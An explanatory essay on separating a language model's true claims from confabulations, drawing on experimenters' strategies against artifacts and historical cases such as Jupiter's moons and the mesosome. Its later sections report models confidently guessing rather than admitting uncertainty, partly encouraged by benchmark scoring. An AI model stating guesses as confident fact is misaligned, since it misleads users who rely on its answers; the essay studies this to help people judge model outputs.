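# Telling a language model's true claims from its confabulations, with the strategies experimenters use against artifacts

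## Artifacts, real results and confabulations

An artifact is a feature of an experimental result that comes from the instrument, the preparation or the analysis rather than from the thing under study. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, asked how anyone knows that a structure seen through a microscope belongs to the specimen and was not produced by the microscope. As late as the 1860s, biologists were debating whether the globules they saw were elements of living matter, and the globules turned out to come from the instrument. The aniline dyes that later made transparent cells visible were mostly poisons, so a biologist who stained a cell was often looking at a dead, damaged one with structures that the staining had caused.

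Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise a similar problem. They write true claims and invented ones in the same fluent prose, so the wording of a sentence may not show which kind it is. Experimenters have spent centuries working out how to separate real results from artifacts. It is an open question how well their methods can also separate a model's true claims from its invented ones, and the answer differs from method to method.

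Talia Dan-Cohen, an anthropologist at Washington University in St. Louis, watched two synthetic biologists struggle for months to convince reviewers that their main result was real. She looked for a standard definition of "artifact" in the philosophy of science, found none, and wrote one with the philosopher Carl Craver. WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result* describes its two parts. The causal part is that some deviant process disrupts the regular link between what researchers observe and what they want to learn about. The practical part is that what they want to learn decides which links count as deviant. For example, kidney stones make a sonogram sparkle. An anatomist treats the sparkle as an artifact because nothing in the kidney looks like that, while a doctor reads it as a sign of stones. Similarly, a lawyer looking for precedents would treat an invented court case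 in a chatbot's answer as an artifact, but someone studying how the model behaves could use it as data.

### The experimenters' strategies

Hacking offered two grounds for trusting a microscope, intervention and independent confirmation. Allan Franklin, who writes on the history and philosophy of physics, thinks this answer is correct but incomplete, because experimenters sometimes have only one type of apparatus or cannot manipulate the object. He and Slobodan Perovic list Hacking's two strategies first and add seven more in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which they revised in 2023.

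1. Intervention: the experimenter changes the object, say by injecting fluid into a cell, and checks that the image changes as expected.
2. Independent confirmation: instruments with different sources of error show the same thing.
3. Calibration: the apparatus reproduces something already known. A new spectrometer should show the Balmer series, a familiar set of lines in the light of hydrogen.
4. Known artifacts: the apparatus shows a distortion that the experimenter knows must be there, such as the spectrum of the solvent on top of the spectrum of the sample.
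5. Elimination: the experimenter rules out the other explanations. Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings excluded faulty telemetry, lightning, dust and effects of the planet's surroundings.
6. The pattern of the results: no plausible malfunction would produce it. Robert Millikan watched between one and two thousand changes of charge on his drops, and every one was a fixed quantity or a very small multiple of it.
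7. A theory of the phenomenon: the results match what a well-supported theory predicts. Two experiments put the mass of the W particle at 81 and 80 GeV, and theory had predicted 82.
8. A theory of the apparatus: the instrument works on well-supported principles, as the electron microscope does.
9. Statistics: chance alone would rarely produce the result. Particle physicists once accepted a bump on a graph that chance produces in 0.27% of places, then tightened the limit to 0.0064% when someone pointed out how many graphs they drew each year.

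Franklin cautions that the strategies are neither exclusive nor exhaustive, that no fixed combination of them guarantees a result, and that physicists have applied them to results that later proved wrong. He calls a result that survives them "valid", which he defines in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* as meaning only that the experimenter has argued for the result in the correct way. Hacking similarly warns that someone who sees black patches on a hot road, in the same place from several angles, may conclude that they are puddles and still be wrong.

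### Two opposite uses of "confabulation"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, in which each token depends on the prompt and on all the tokens before it:

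P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Training sets these probabilities, initially by having the model predict text that people wrote. Unless a developer connects the model to a search engine or some other tool, no step in the loop checks the sentence against the world. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) points out that modelling the distribution of human language yields plausible sequences, which is different from establishing truth. The same loop also produces the model's many true answers, so knowing how the text is generated is not enough to tell whether a particular sentence is true.

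A confabulation is a false claim that a language model makes without signalling doubt. Many papers call this "hallucination" but use the word loosely. When a model says that it is unsure or doesn't know, it is expressing uncertainty rather than confabulating, and the reader at least has a warning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% of them defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but 4 reported having done so in their own work. The distinction matters in practice because a detector can score well by flagging answers in which the model has already admitted doubt.

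*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with an irrelevant detail such as the random seed, the number that fixes the program's chance picks. Given identical instructions to name the molecular target of the drug Sotorasib, a model sometimes answered "KRASG12 C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRASG12 D", which is not. If the model gives the final letter C a probability of 70% and D 30%, and the program picks tokens according to these probabilities, about three runs in ten will end in a confabulation. If the program always takes the likeliest token instead, every run will end in C, or in D if the percentages are reversed. The paper explicitly excludes errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training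 data contained a common misconception.

Kim and colleagues define confabulations as consistent errors. They fix a model, a question and a set of test conditions: rewordings that add no hints, different instructions, and different sampling settings. They then assign one of three labels to a wrong answer to the original question.

- Semantic illusion: at least one condition brings out the correct answer.
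- Expressed uncertainty: no condition brings out the correct answer, but at least one brings out an admission of doubt.
- Confabulation: every condition brings out a wrong answer without any admission of doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from an old finding in psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" comes from the clinic, where patients with brain damage fill gaps in memory with false stories that they believe. So the wrong answer about Sotorasib counts as a confabulation in Farquhar's usage and a semantic illusion in Kim's. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, still follows the earlier usage, applying "confabulation" to answers that are arbitrary or contradict one another across repeated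 generations.

To avoid the clash, this section calls confabulations either unstable or stable. An unstable confabulation changes or disappears when someone repeats or rewords the question. A stable one stays wrong, without any sign of doubt, however someone repeats or rewords the question. Unstable confabulations correspond to Farquhar's usage and stable ones roughly to Kim's. The fit with Kim's is only rough because some questions draw a different wrong answer every time. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat for the function of stard10, a protein that transfers lipids, one answer said it regulated a growth pathway, another the cell's skeleton, and a third genetic recombination. If no rewording ever brought up lipid transfer, this would also be a confabulation under Kim's definition. It would still be unstable, because anyone who repeats the question can see that something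 is wrong.

Whether a confabulation counts as stable also depends on how thoroughly experimenters test it. Trying more rewordings may turn up a correct answer that a shorter list missed, which lowers the count of stable confabulations, but it can never raise the count. Any such count is therefore an upper limit. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, adding one instruction that invited the model to admit doubt turned most of the confabulations into expressions of uncertainty.

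None of these definitions refers to where an error came from. By contrast, the philosopher Charles Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, defines a hallucination as an error that the model introduces in generating its output, so a model that faithfully reproduces a mistake in its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. That distinction is sensible for a philosopher or an engineer, but a reader who has only the answer cannot tell the two kinds of error apart, so the broader definition is the useful one for that reader.

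### True claims and tracking claims

A model's claim can be true and still be an artifact, even though confabulations are false by definition. A claim tracks the world if the model would have said something else had the fact been different, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of an obscure chemist about whom it has no information. It answers "14 March" because a birthday has to be some date, and 14 March happens to be right. Had she been born on 2 June, the model would still have answered "14 March". The answer is true but an artifact, because her actual birthday had no influence on it.

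A reading can also be false and still track what it measures. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is wrong every time, but its readings rise and fall with the temperature, so they become useful once someone notices the offset. No similar correction would make the birthday guesses useful, however many someone collects.

Language models are connected to facts mostly through human writing, and that connection can fail. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a history of human testimony supports a model's claim only if corrections based on the subject itself survived the selection of texts and the training. Otherwise, a model may be influenced by a great deal of writing about a topic and still make claims about it that don't depend on the facts.

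Marking a model's answers against a key measures how many are true, including lucky guesses. With four options per question, pure guessing scores 25% on average. Someone who needs one date can check it, but relying on the model's next hundred answers without checking them requires evidence that its answers track the truth. A correct answer by itself is rather weak evidence of that.

### What a passed test is worth

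Since none of the strategies gives a guarantee, it helps to know how far a passed test should raise confidence. Bayes's rule gives the answer in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the test result is if the claim is true than if it is confabulated. In 1984, Franklin and the philosopher Colin Howson worked out how the experimenters' strategies fit into a Bayesian philosophy of science, according to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this reading, experimenters use each strategy to look for an observation that would be likely if the result were real and unlikely if it were an artifact.

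If a model makes 1,000 claims and 800 are true, the prior odds that a claim is true are 4 to 1. An experimenter could ask each question again and pass the claims that the model repeats. If 95% of the true claims pass, and 60% of the confabulations are stable enough to pass too, the test passes 760 true claims and 120 confabulations. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and confidence in a claim that passed rises from 80% to 760/880, or about 86%. A stronger test, such as a search in a good reference work, might pass 95% of the true claims but only 5% of the confabulations. Then 760 true claims and 10 confabulations would pass, the likelihood ratio would be 19, and confidence would rise to about 99%.

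The two tests treat true claims identically and differ only in how many confabulations they pass. A study that reports only how often true claims pass therefore omits the most important number.

Failing a test has its own likelihood ratio, separate from that of passing. In the repetition test, 40 true claims and 80 confabulations fail, so confidence in a claim that fails drops from 80% to 33%. On these figures, failing the repetition test lowers confidence much more than passing raises it. Confidence after a test also depends on the share of the model's claims that are true to begin with. On obscure questions, where that share is perhaps only 20%, even a pass on the stronger test leaves confidence at about 83%.

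Likelihood ratios multiply only when the tests err independently. Two weak tests with a ratio of 1.6 each would together raise confidence from 80% to about 91%, provided that confabulations that pass one test are no more likely than other confabulations to pass the second. Running the same repetition test twice does not meet this condition, because the stable confabulations that pass the first round also pass the second. This is why the experimenters' list includes independent confirmation, meaning agreement between methods that do not share the same sources of error. When Hacking calls it a "preposterous coincidence" for two unrelated physical processes to produce the same false pattern, he is in effect claiming an enormous likelihood ratio.

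### Is a language model an instrument?

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model is enough like an instrument for experimenters' strategies against artifacts to apply to it. Mallory (2025) defends the view that it is in *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices*. But Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that trust in deep learning, the technique behind language models, reduces neither to trust in instruments nor to trust in experts. A mercury thermometer exploits a law-like physical process, and a computer simulation carries out a procedure informed by theory. Scientists can assess both processes, but they cannot assess a trained network in that way. Its track record is not an adequate substitute, because models that score equally well on test data can behave very differently in use. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, distinguishes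 classical from learned instruments by the source of the relation between what they detect and what they display. The designers of a classical instrument specify that relation in advance, on physical grounds, and calibration then stabilises it. A learned instrument acquires the relation in training, so it also depends on training data and modelling choices that users often cannot inspect.

It is also disputed whether the outputs are claims at all. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that literal meaning requires intentions which a model cannot plausibly have. It allows, however, that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs. People similarly read temperatures from a column of mercury, which doesn't mean anything either. Being able to learn from the outputs in this way is enough for comparing true claims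 with confabulations.

Duede's objection is more serious, but it affects some strategies more than others. It rules out the eighth strategy on the list, which is to trust an apparatus because a good theory explains how it works. It also weakens calibration, since success on known cases may not carry over to new ones. Intervention and independent confirmation are less affected. The biologists Hacking describes used both while knowing hardly any optics, and they kept believing their images even after physicists had overturned the theory of the microscope.

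## Historical cases: how telescopes and microscopes came to be believed

People trusted telescopes and microscopes long before anyone could properly explain how they worked. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whose view Hacking discusses, argues that we see through some telescopes but not through a microscope. His reason is that someone could in principle travel to Jupiter and look at its moons, while nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature. Nobody could make the trip to Jupiter in 1610 either, but Galileo's contemporaries had other ways to check what they saw, and much of their argument was about what those checks were worth.

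### Jupiter's moons

On 7 January 1610, Galileo pointed a telescope that magnified about 20 times at Jupiter and saw three small stars in a line beside it, which he took for ordinary background stars. *Replication or Monopoly?* (Biagioli, 2001) follows the next nights through Galileo's log. On 8 January all three stars were west of the planet, and Galileo assumed that Jupiter had moved, although according to his tables it should have been moving the other way. After a cloudy night he found only two stars, both to the east. By 11 January he had decided that they were planets accompanying Jupiter, and on 13 January, with a steadier mount, he found a fourth. About 40% of his book *Sidereus Nuncius*, published that March, describes the moons' positions, in more than sixty arrangements over 44 nearly consecutive nights.

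These tedious pages were the main evidence. Early telescopes produced coloured fringes, blurs and double images, so a few bright dots near a planet proved little. Dots that shifted from night to night along one plane were much harder to blame on the lenses. Luca Valerio, a mathematician in Rome, argued in 1611 that the same glass, pointed in the same way at the same planet, could not put the dots in different places on different evenings, because an unchanging cause does not have changing effects. The moons also fit Kepler's third law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Galileo promised 10,000 scudi, ten times his yearly salary, to anyone who could build a telescope that showed moons around one planet but not around the others.

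People who looked through a telescope for only a night or two had none of this evidence. On 24 and 25 April 1610, Galileo demonstrated his telescope in Bologna at the house of Giovanni Magini, a rival professor of mathematics, and it went badly. Magini's assistant Martin Horky wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that the telescope worked wonderfully on earthly objects but poorly in the sky, where it showed single stars as double. According to Museo Galileo's *Martin Horky*, Horky and Magini maintained that Jupiter's moons were an optical illusion, and Horky had a pamphlet against Galileo printed that year. Yet the pamphlet records two spots near Jupiter on the first night and four on the second, and Biagioli found the same arrangements in Galileo's log. Horky therefore saw the same spots as Galileo but disagreed about what they were, which was reasonable after two nights with an instrument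 that doubled stars. More nights might have changed his mind, but Galileo had to return to Padua to teach.

Galileo did little to help other astronomers confirm his discovery. Biagioli argues that he feared competitors more than doubters, so he sent telescopes to princes and cardinals and published almost nothing about how to make the lenses. Other people confirmed the moons anyway:

- Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular background in astronomy or optics, built his own telescope and saw them in May.
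- Kepler had endorsed the discovery in April without seeing the moons. He asked Galileo for a telescope and never got one, but between 30 August and 9 September he observed with one that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne.
- The Jesuit mathematicians of the Collegio Romano in Rome used telescopes that came from Santini or from one of their own students. Their senior member, Christoph Clavius, had reportedly said that Galileo must have put the moons into the telescope himself. After several sightings in November he was still unsure that they were planets. Two weeks of daily observation convinced him, and he wrote to Galileo on 17 December to confirm them.

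Some of the confirmations are stronger evidence than others. Kepler looked through Galileo's lenses, so any flaw in those lenses could have misled him too. Santini and the Jesuits used other lenses, and the Jesuits weren't followers of Copernicus, so they had no theory that required Jupiter to have moons. But all of them used the same basic design, and a flaw in it could in principle have misled everyone. Valerio's argument from motion addresses that possibility, because the moons moved from one evening to the next while the design stayed the same.

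### Success on Earth and use in the sky

Telescope users could also test the instrument on things they could visit. In April 1611, guests on the Janiculum hill in Rome used Galileo's telescope to count the windows of a palace sixteen Italian miles away. They also read an inscription two miles away, including the full stops between the letters. They then looked at the planets, staying until one in the morning, but failed to agree on what they saw.

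In *Against Method*, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argues that the telescope's success on Earth did not justify trusting it in the sky. Many of Galileo's contemporaries believed that the heavens were made of different matter and obeyed different laws. Nobody had seen a planet up close, so observers could not discount the coloured fringes and distortions that a lens adds, as they could when looking at a palace they knew. The sky also lacks the cues that help us judge size and distance on the ground, such as overlapping objects and a familiar background. Feyerabend thinks that only a new theory of light and vision could have justified extending that trust to the sky, and that Galileo did not have one. In October 1610 Galileo was still trying to get Kepler's 1604 book on optics.

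Feyerabend is right that a good record in one domain does not automatically extend to another. The doubling of stars that Horky saw was a real defect of the telescope, which daytime tests on buildings had not exposed. But Feyerabend goes too far in claiming that only a theory could have shown that the telescope was reliable in the sky. Clavius and his colleagues showed this by observing the motion of Jupiter's moons for weeks, and Biagioli finds no sign that the lack of a satisfactory theory of the telescope caused the rejections.

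### Saturn's companions

Saturn puzzled astronomers for much longer. In 1610 Galileo saw a disc flanked by two smaller ones. In 1612 the side discs had disappeared, and by 1616 he was describing handles attached to the planet. In the winter of 1655–56 Christiaan Huygens worked out that a tilted ring surrounds Saturn. The ring looks broad at some times and vanishes when it is edge-on to us. Linda Hall Library's *Christiaan Huygens* describes the folding plate of his predecessors' drawings in his 1659 book on Saturn.

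The historian Albert Van Helden thinks that early observers who reported odd shapes around Saturn often had good enough lenses. Several observers before Huygens drew pictures in which a modern viewer would recognise a ring, but for decades they had the wrong model of the planet in mind. If so, the false shapes came partly from the observers, and better lenses alone would not have removed them. The usual explanation is that poor lenses produced the shapes, and Astronomy's *July 30, 1610* (2025) credits Huygens's better telescope with the solution.

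The drawings were false but still useful. Like the thermometer that always reads too high, they tracked something real, because the shapes in them changed with the tilt of the ring. Huygens could therefore explain the old drawings rather than discard them. Galileo had even predicted quite accurately when and how the vanished side discs would return. A successful prediction is usually good evidence for a theory, but Galileo's came from a model that wrongly treated the discs as satellites.

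### Leeuwenhoek's animals and the test plates

Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant in Delft, wrote to the Royal Society in London on 9 October 1676 that he had found vast numbers of tiny living animals in rainwater and in water he had soaked pepper in. Like Galileo, he kept his best methods to himself. A year later he sent statements from eight witnesses, including clergymen and a notary. Some of them estimated that a drop the size of a millet grain held tens of thousands of animals. The statements made it unlikely that he had lied or imagined things, but they couldn't rule out a fault in his microscopes, because the witnesses had looked through the same ones.

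Robert Hooke, who ran the Royal Society's experiments, could check Leeuwenhoek's report of tiny animals in pepper water because he prepared his own pepper water and made his own instruments. He failed at first, but on 15 November 1677 he succeeded and showed the animals to several members, including the architect Christopher Wren. The next year he published his method so that others could repeat it.

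In the nineteenth century, microscopists began to compare lenses on standard test objects. Some used the scales of moths and butterflies, which carry lines so fine that only a good lens separates them. From the 1840s the German instrument maker Friedrich Nobert sold glass plates with machine-ruled bands of increasingly fine parallel lines. Microscopists knew the number of lines on a moth's scale only from other microscopes, but Nobert knew the spacing on his plates from the settings of his machine. Someone who counted the wrong number of lines in a band was therefore seeing spurious ones.

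### The mesosome

Electron microscopes show much finer detail than light microscopes but require harsher preparation. The specimen sits in a vacuum and has to be extremely thin, so microbiologists typically killed their bacteria with chemical fixatives, dried them, embedded them in resin and cut them into slices. In the 1950s and 1960s they saw a bag-shaped membrane structure in many of these slices and named it the mesosome. Some thought it had a role in cell division. As late as 1975, one journal published a review of nearly sixty pages titled "Mesosomes: Membranous Bacterial Organelles".

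The mesosome turned out to be an artifact. *Two Artists Combine Art, Science, and Skepticism*, in *Skeptical Inquirer*, says that researchers realised this in the late 1970s, when they found no mesosomes in cells that they hadn't fixed chemically. The cell membrane was real, but chemical fixation had folded it. Repeating the experiment had not exposed the error because the same chemicals kept producing the same folds.

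Three scholars disagree about how microbiologists found out that the mesosome was an artifact. Nicolas Rasmussen, a historian of science, used the case in 1993 to test "robustness", which is roughly independent confirmation. Sylvia Culp (1994) summarises his case in *Defending Robustness*. For 15 years, microscopists treated images from a variety of preparation techniques as support for the mesosome, and the agreement between them was misleading. Rasmussen concluded that microscopists had not used robustness to decide reliably between conflicting observations. He compared the episode to a dispute over gravity waves in which scientists judged experiments by their results. Culp defended robustness and argued that microbiologists had in effect used it, or could have, to refute the mesosome. Robert Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejected her account as well. He thinks microbiologists relied on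 "reliable process reasoning", in which they first had grounds to consider a preparation method reliable and then accepted the results it produced.

Suppose that each of five methods always shows a structure that is really there, and has a one-in-five chance of showing one that isn't. If the methods err independently, the chance that all five show the same false structure is at most 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of at least 1/0.00032, or 3,125. But if a false structure comes from a step that all five share, they all show it whenever one of them does, and the ratio is only 1/0.2, or 5, the same as for a single method.

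So Rasmussen's example does not refute robustness if the techniques shared the step that caused the folds. But scientists may not know which steps matter. Papers in Hudson's bibliography show that microbiologists did look for an outside check. In freeze-etching, a microscopist freezes a cell, breaks it open and makes a replica of the broken surface. A 1968 paper described mesosomes after freeze-etching, and the title of a 1969 paper said that this apparently different method had verified how well chemical fixation, the suspect method, preserves a bacterium's fine structure.

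Later experimenters varied the suspect step, fixation. A 1971 paper examined how changing the fixation affects membranes, and a 1976 paper compared fixed with unfixed cells. The title of a 1981 paper called mesosomes "method dependent artifacts". Varying the fixation was more informative than adding another technique that also showed the mesosome, because it tested whether the structure depended on the bacterium or on the preparation.

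Hudson seems right that counting techniques could not have settled whether mesosomes were real, since for years more techniques showed them than did not. His own account needs a reason to trust rapid freezing that does not assume an answer to that question. Speed is one such reason, because freezing can stop a cell in a fraction of a second, while chemicals take longer to work and give membranes time to move. Culp could reply that scientists trust this reason partly because several kinds of evidence support it, so the two accounts may be closer than the dispute suggests.

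### Which checks carry over to language models

Anyone can test a language model on questions with known answers, much as Galileo's guests could have gone to the palace and counted the windows. Feyerabend's objection applies more strongly to these tests than it did to tests of the telescope, because people often want a model's help with questions they cannot answer themselves, which tend to be more obscure than the test questions. Light turned out to obey the same laws on Earth and in the sky, but no similar law guarantees that a model that is right about well-documented subjects will be right about obscure ones. A model's errors are also harder to recognise than a telescope's. Astronomers learned to attribute coloured fringes to the lens because the fringes appeared around whatever they looked at, whereas an invented date looks like a correct one.

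Valerio's argument from motion was that his telescope stayed the same while the view changed, so the cause of the change had to lie outside the telescope. Asking a language model the same question ten times doesn't support a similar argument. The facts stay the same, but the answers may differ because the program picks tokens by chance, so the cause of the change lies inside the instrument. If the answers don't differ, the model may have learned the fact or may have a stable confabulation. To make an argument like Valerio's, an experimenter would have to change something outside the model, such as a document it reads, and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

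Galileo's 10,000-scudi challenge is easier to apply to language models. A telescope that created moons around Jupiter should have created them around Mars too. Similarly, an experimenter can ask a model for the biography of a chemist who never existed. If the model supplies one, there is less reason to trust its biographies of real but obscure chemists.

Independent instruments are harder to find for language models. Flaws in Galileo's lenses could not carry over to Santini's, but companies train their models on overlapping collections of text, so two models may share an error. Their agreement may be more like that of two witnesses at Leeuwenhoek's microscope than that of Leeuwenhoek and Hooke, who used separate microscopes. The court's own records are a better check on whether a cited case exists than a second chatbot is.

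Developers also replace their models within months, and a new version may correct some of the old version's answers and spoil others, so users cannot simply transfer the trust they had built up in the old one. Fast replacement did not cause this problem for telescopes. Galileo went from a 3-power telescope to a 20-power one in about four months, and had a 30-power one within seven. Better telescopes went on showing Jupiter's moons, usually more clearly. Microbiologists took roughly two decades to expose the mesosome as an artifact, and nobody is likely to study a single version of a chatbot for that long. Testers can reuse the same questions on successive versions, as microscopists used Nobert's plates on many lenses, but a model may have seen the questions and their answers in its training data, a problem that did not arise with lenses.

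### The limits of hindsight

Historians chose these episodes knowing how they ended. If Jupiter's moons had been an illusion, historians would now remember Horky as the careful observer who noticed the double stars, and Kepler as the man who endorsed a discovery before he had seen it. Scholars also know about the famous failures, such as the mesosome and N-rays (a radiation that French physicists reported in 1903 and that did not exist), only because someone caught them, and any artifacts that nobody has caught are still counted as discoveries.

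We can't calculate likelihood ratios from case histories, because nobody has a complete list of the real results or of the artifacts. *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (Hudson, 2003) reports that Rasmussen harshly criticised philosophers in 2001 for basing their claims about science on its history, using the mesosome as his example. The dispute over the mesosome gives him some support, since three scholars studied the episode and each reached a different conclusion about what had settled it. A single case can still show that a check is fallible. In the mesosome case, many techniques agreed for 15 years and were wrong, but one case can't establish how often that happens.

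## Studies of mechanism: what produces confabulations

Elimination, which Franklin also calls the Sherlock Holmes strategy, is only as good as the list of other explanations and the reasons for rejecting them. His example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the report of electric discharges in Saturn's rings. Both Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 observed the discharges, which he counts as independent confirmation.

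The conclusion now looks wrong. Later work, including observations by the Cassini spacecraft, traced the discharges to lightning storms in Saturn's atmosphere. The scientists had considered lightning but ruled it out too soon. The agreement between the two Voyagers showed that the discharges were real, but both spacecraft would have recorded them whatever their source.

Ruling out explanations can also fail because the true one was never considered. In the search for weak neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction, physicists had to show that stray neutrons could not explain all their events. One of them, David Cline, said he didn't "see how to make these effects" go away. He was right about the currents, but someone could also say this because they hadn't thought of the true explanation.

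Suppose a language model makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are confabulations. Experimenters know what caused 15 of the confabulations, and their tests catch all 15 without rejecting a true claim. Confidence in the remaining claims rises to 80/85, or about 94%. Repeating the tests can't raise it further, because the last five confabulations come from a cause nobody is testing for.

Researchers can often trace an error in a traditional scientific model to one parameter and correct it there. Rathkopf argues that this is impossible with deep networks, because it is unclear whether their individual parameters represent anything. Efforts to eliminate confabulation therefore have to start from its general causes, and the evidence for some of these is much better than for others.

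### Facts that are rare in the training text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

The paper explains such errors by comparing two tasks, generating statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. It considers a set of plausible statements, V of them valid and E of them errors, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. In an imaginary test, half the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

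error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test it gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability the training text gives them. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

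The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability of more than 1/E, while the error makes up 1/(2E) of the test. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the model rejects a valid statement, it has given that statement too little probability. A calibrated model must put the missing probability on other statements that it rejects, and nearly all of those are errors when E is much larger than V.

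Of the 365 possible dates for a chemist's birthday, one is valid and 364 are errors. If the birthday never appears in the training text, a model with no other information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The bound on its error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the 364/365 expected from guessing.

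Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using Alan Turing's method for working out how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher logs 1,000 sightings and 50 of them are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 5%. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once can be used to estimate how many questions will concern facts that never appear. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts seen once are used only to estimate how many others are missing, and may not be the ones the model gets wrong.

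Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, give the full bound. It applies to facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts seen once and N is the number of training examples. If s is 20%, E is 364 and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million. So the simple 20% rule is a good approximation only for very large training sets.

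The theory explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong but often invent the birthdays of obscure people. It explains invented references less well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear many times in the training text and few should appear only once, yet models are notorious for making references up. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 version, and point out that the theory gives only a lower bound on errors, so models can make more. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

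"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains miscounted letters in a similar way. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters are not separate in its input. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. The error did not come from a missing fact, so more training text about the word would not have been the obvious fix.

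OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the 2025 paper, argues that confabulation isn't inevitable, as some people conclude from such theorems, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Rathkopf thinks that errors are inevitable in any model that generates complex new outputs. For example, there are about 10^130 possible proteins with a length of 100 amino acids, and no training set could show which regions of such a space are real. The two positions are compatible because a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise declines will never confabulate, but it also won't generate new outputs such as proteins.

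### Scoring that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and give better answers, which could teach a model to say that it doesn't know a birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 points on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance scores more than "I don't know". If the tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, the 60% guess would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and the model would do better to abstain unless its guess had more than a 75% chance of being right.

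"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, while the tenth, WildBench, gave a little. Such scoring can favor a model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gets about three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

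The 2026 paper also reports an experiment in which each of four leading models from late 2025 answered every SimpleQA question twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two inconsistent. GPT-5's correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, while its wrong answers, calculated from the published scores, fell from about 44% to 14%. Most users would presumably prefer GPT-5 with this check, but a developer who compares accuracy alone would reject it.

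This shows that the usual scoring favours guessing. It is weaker evidence that scoring caused the guessing, since the experimenters changed only the instructions given to finished models, not how developers trained or selected them. When told that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, all four models still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Years of scoring that rewarded guessing could explain this, but so could an inability to tell which answers are wrong. Later training can also make wrong answers more confident, whether or not it changes how often a model abstains.

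### Falsehoods in the training text

Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text to show that confabulations would arise even then. Real training text contains many errors, and models reproduce some of them by the same mechanism that produces true claims. If many pages repeat a misconception, the false continuation becomes the most likely one. Further training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to Kalai and colleagues, but it can only target errors that somebody has noticed.

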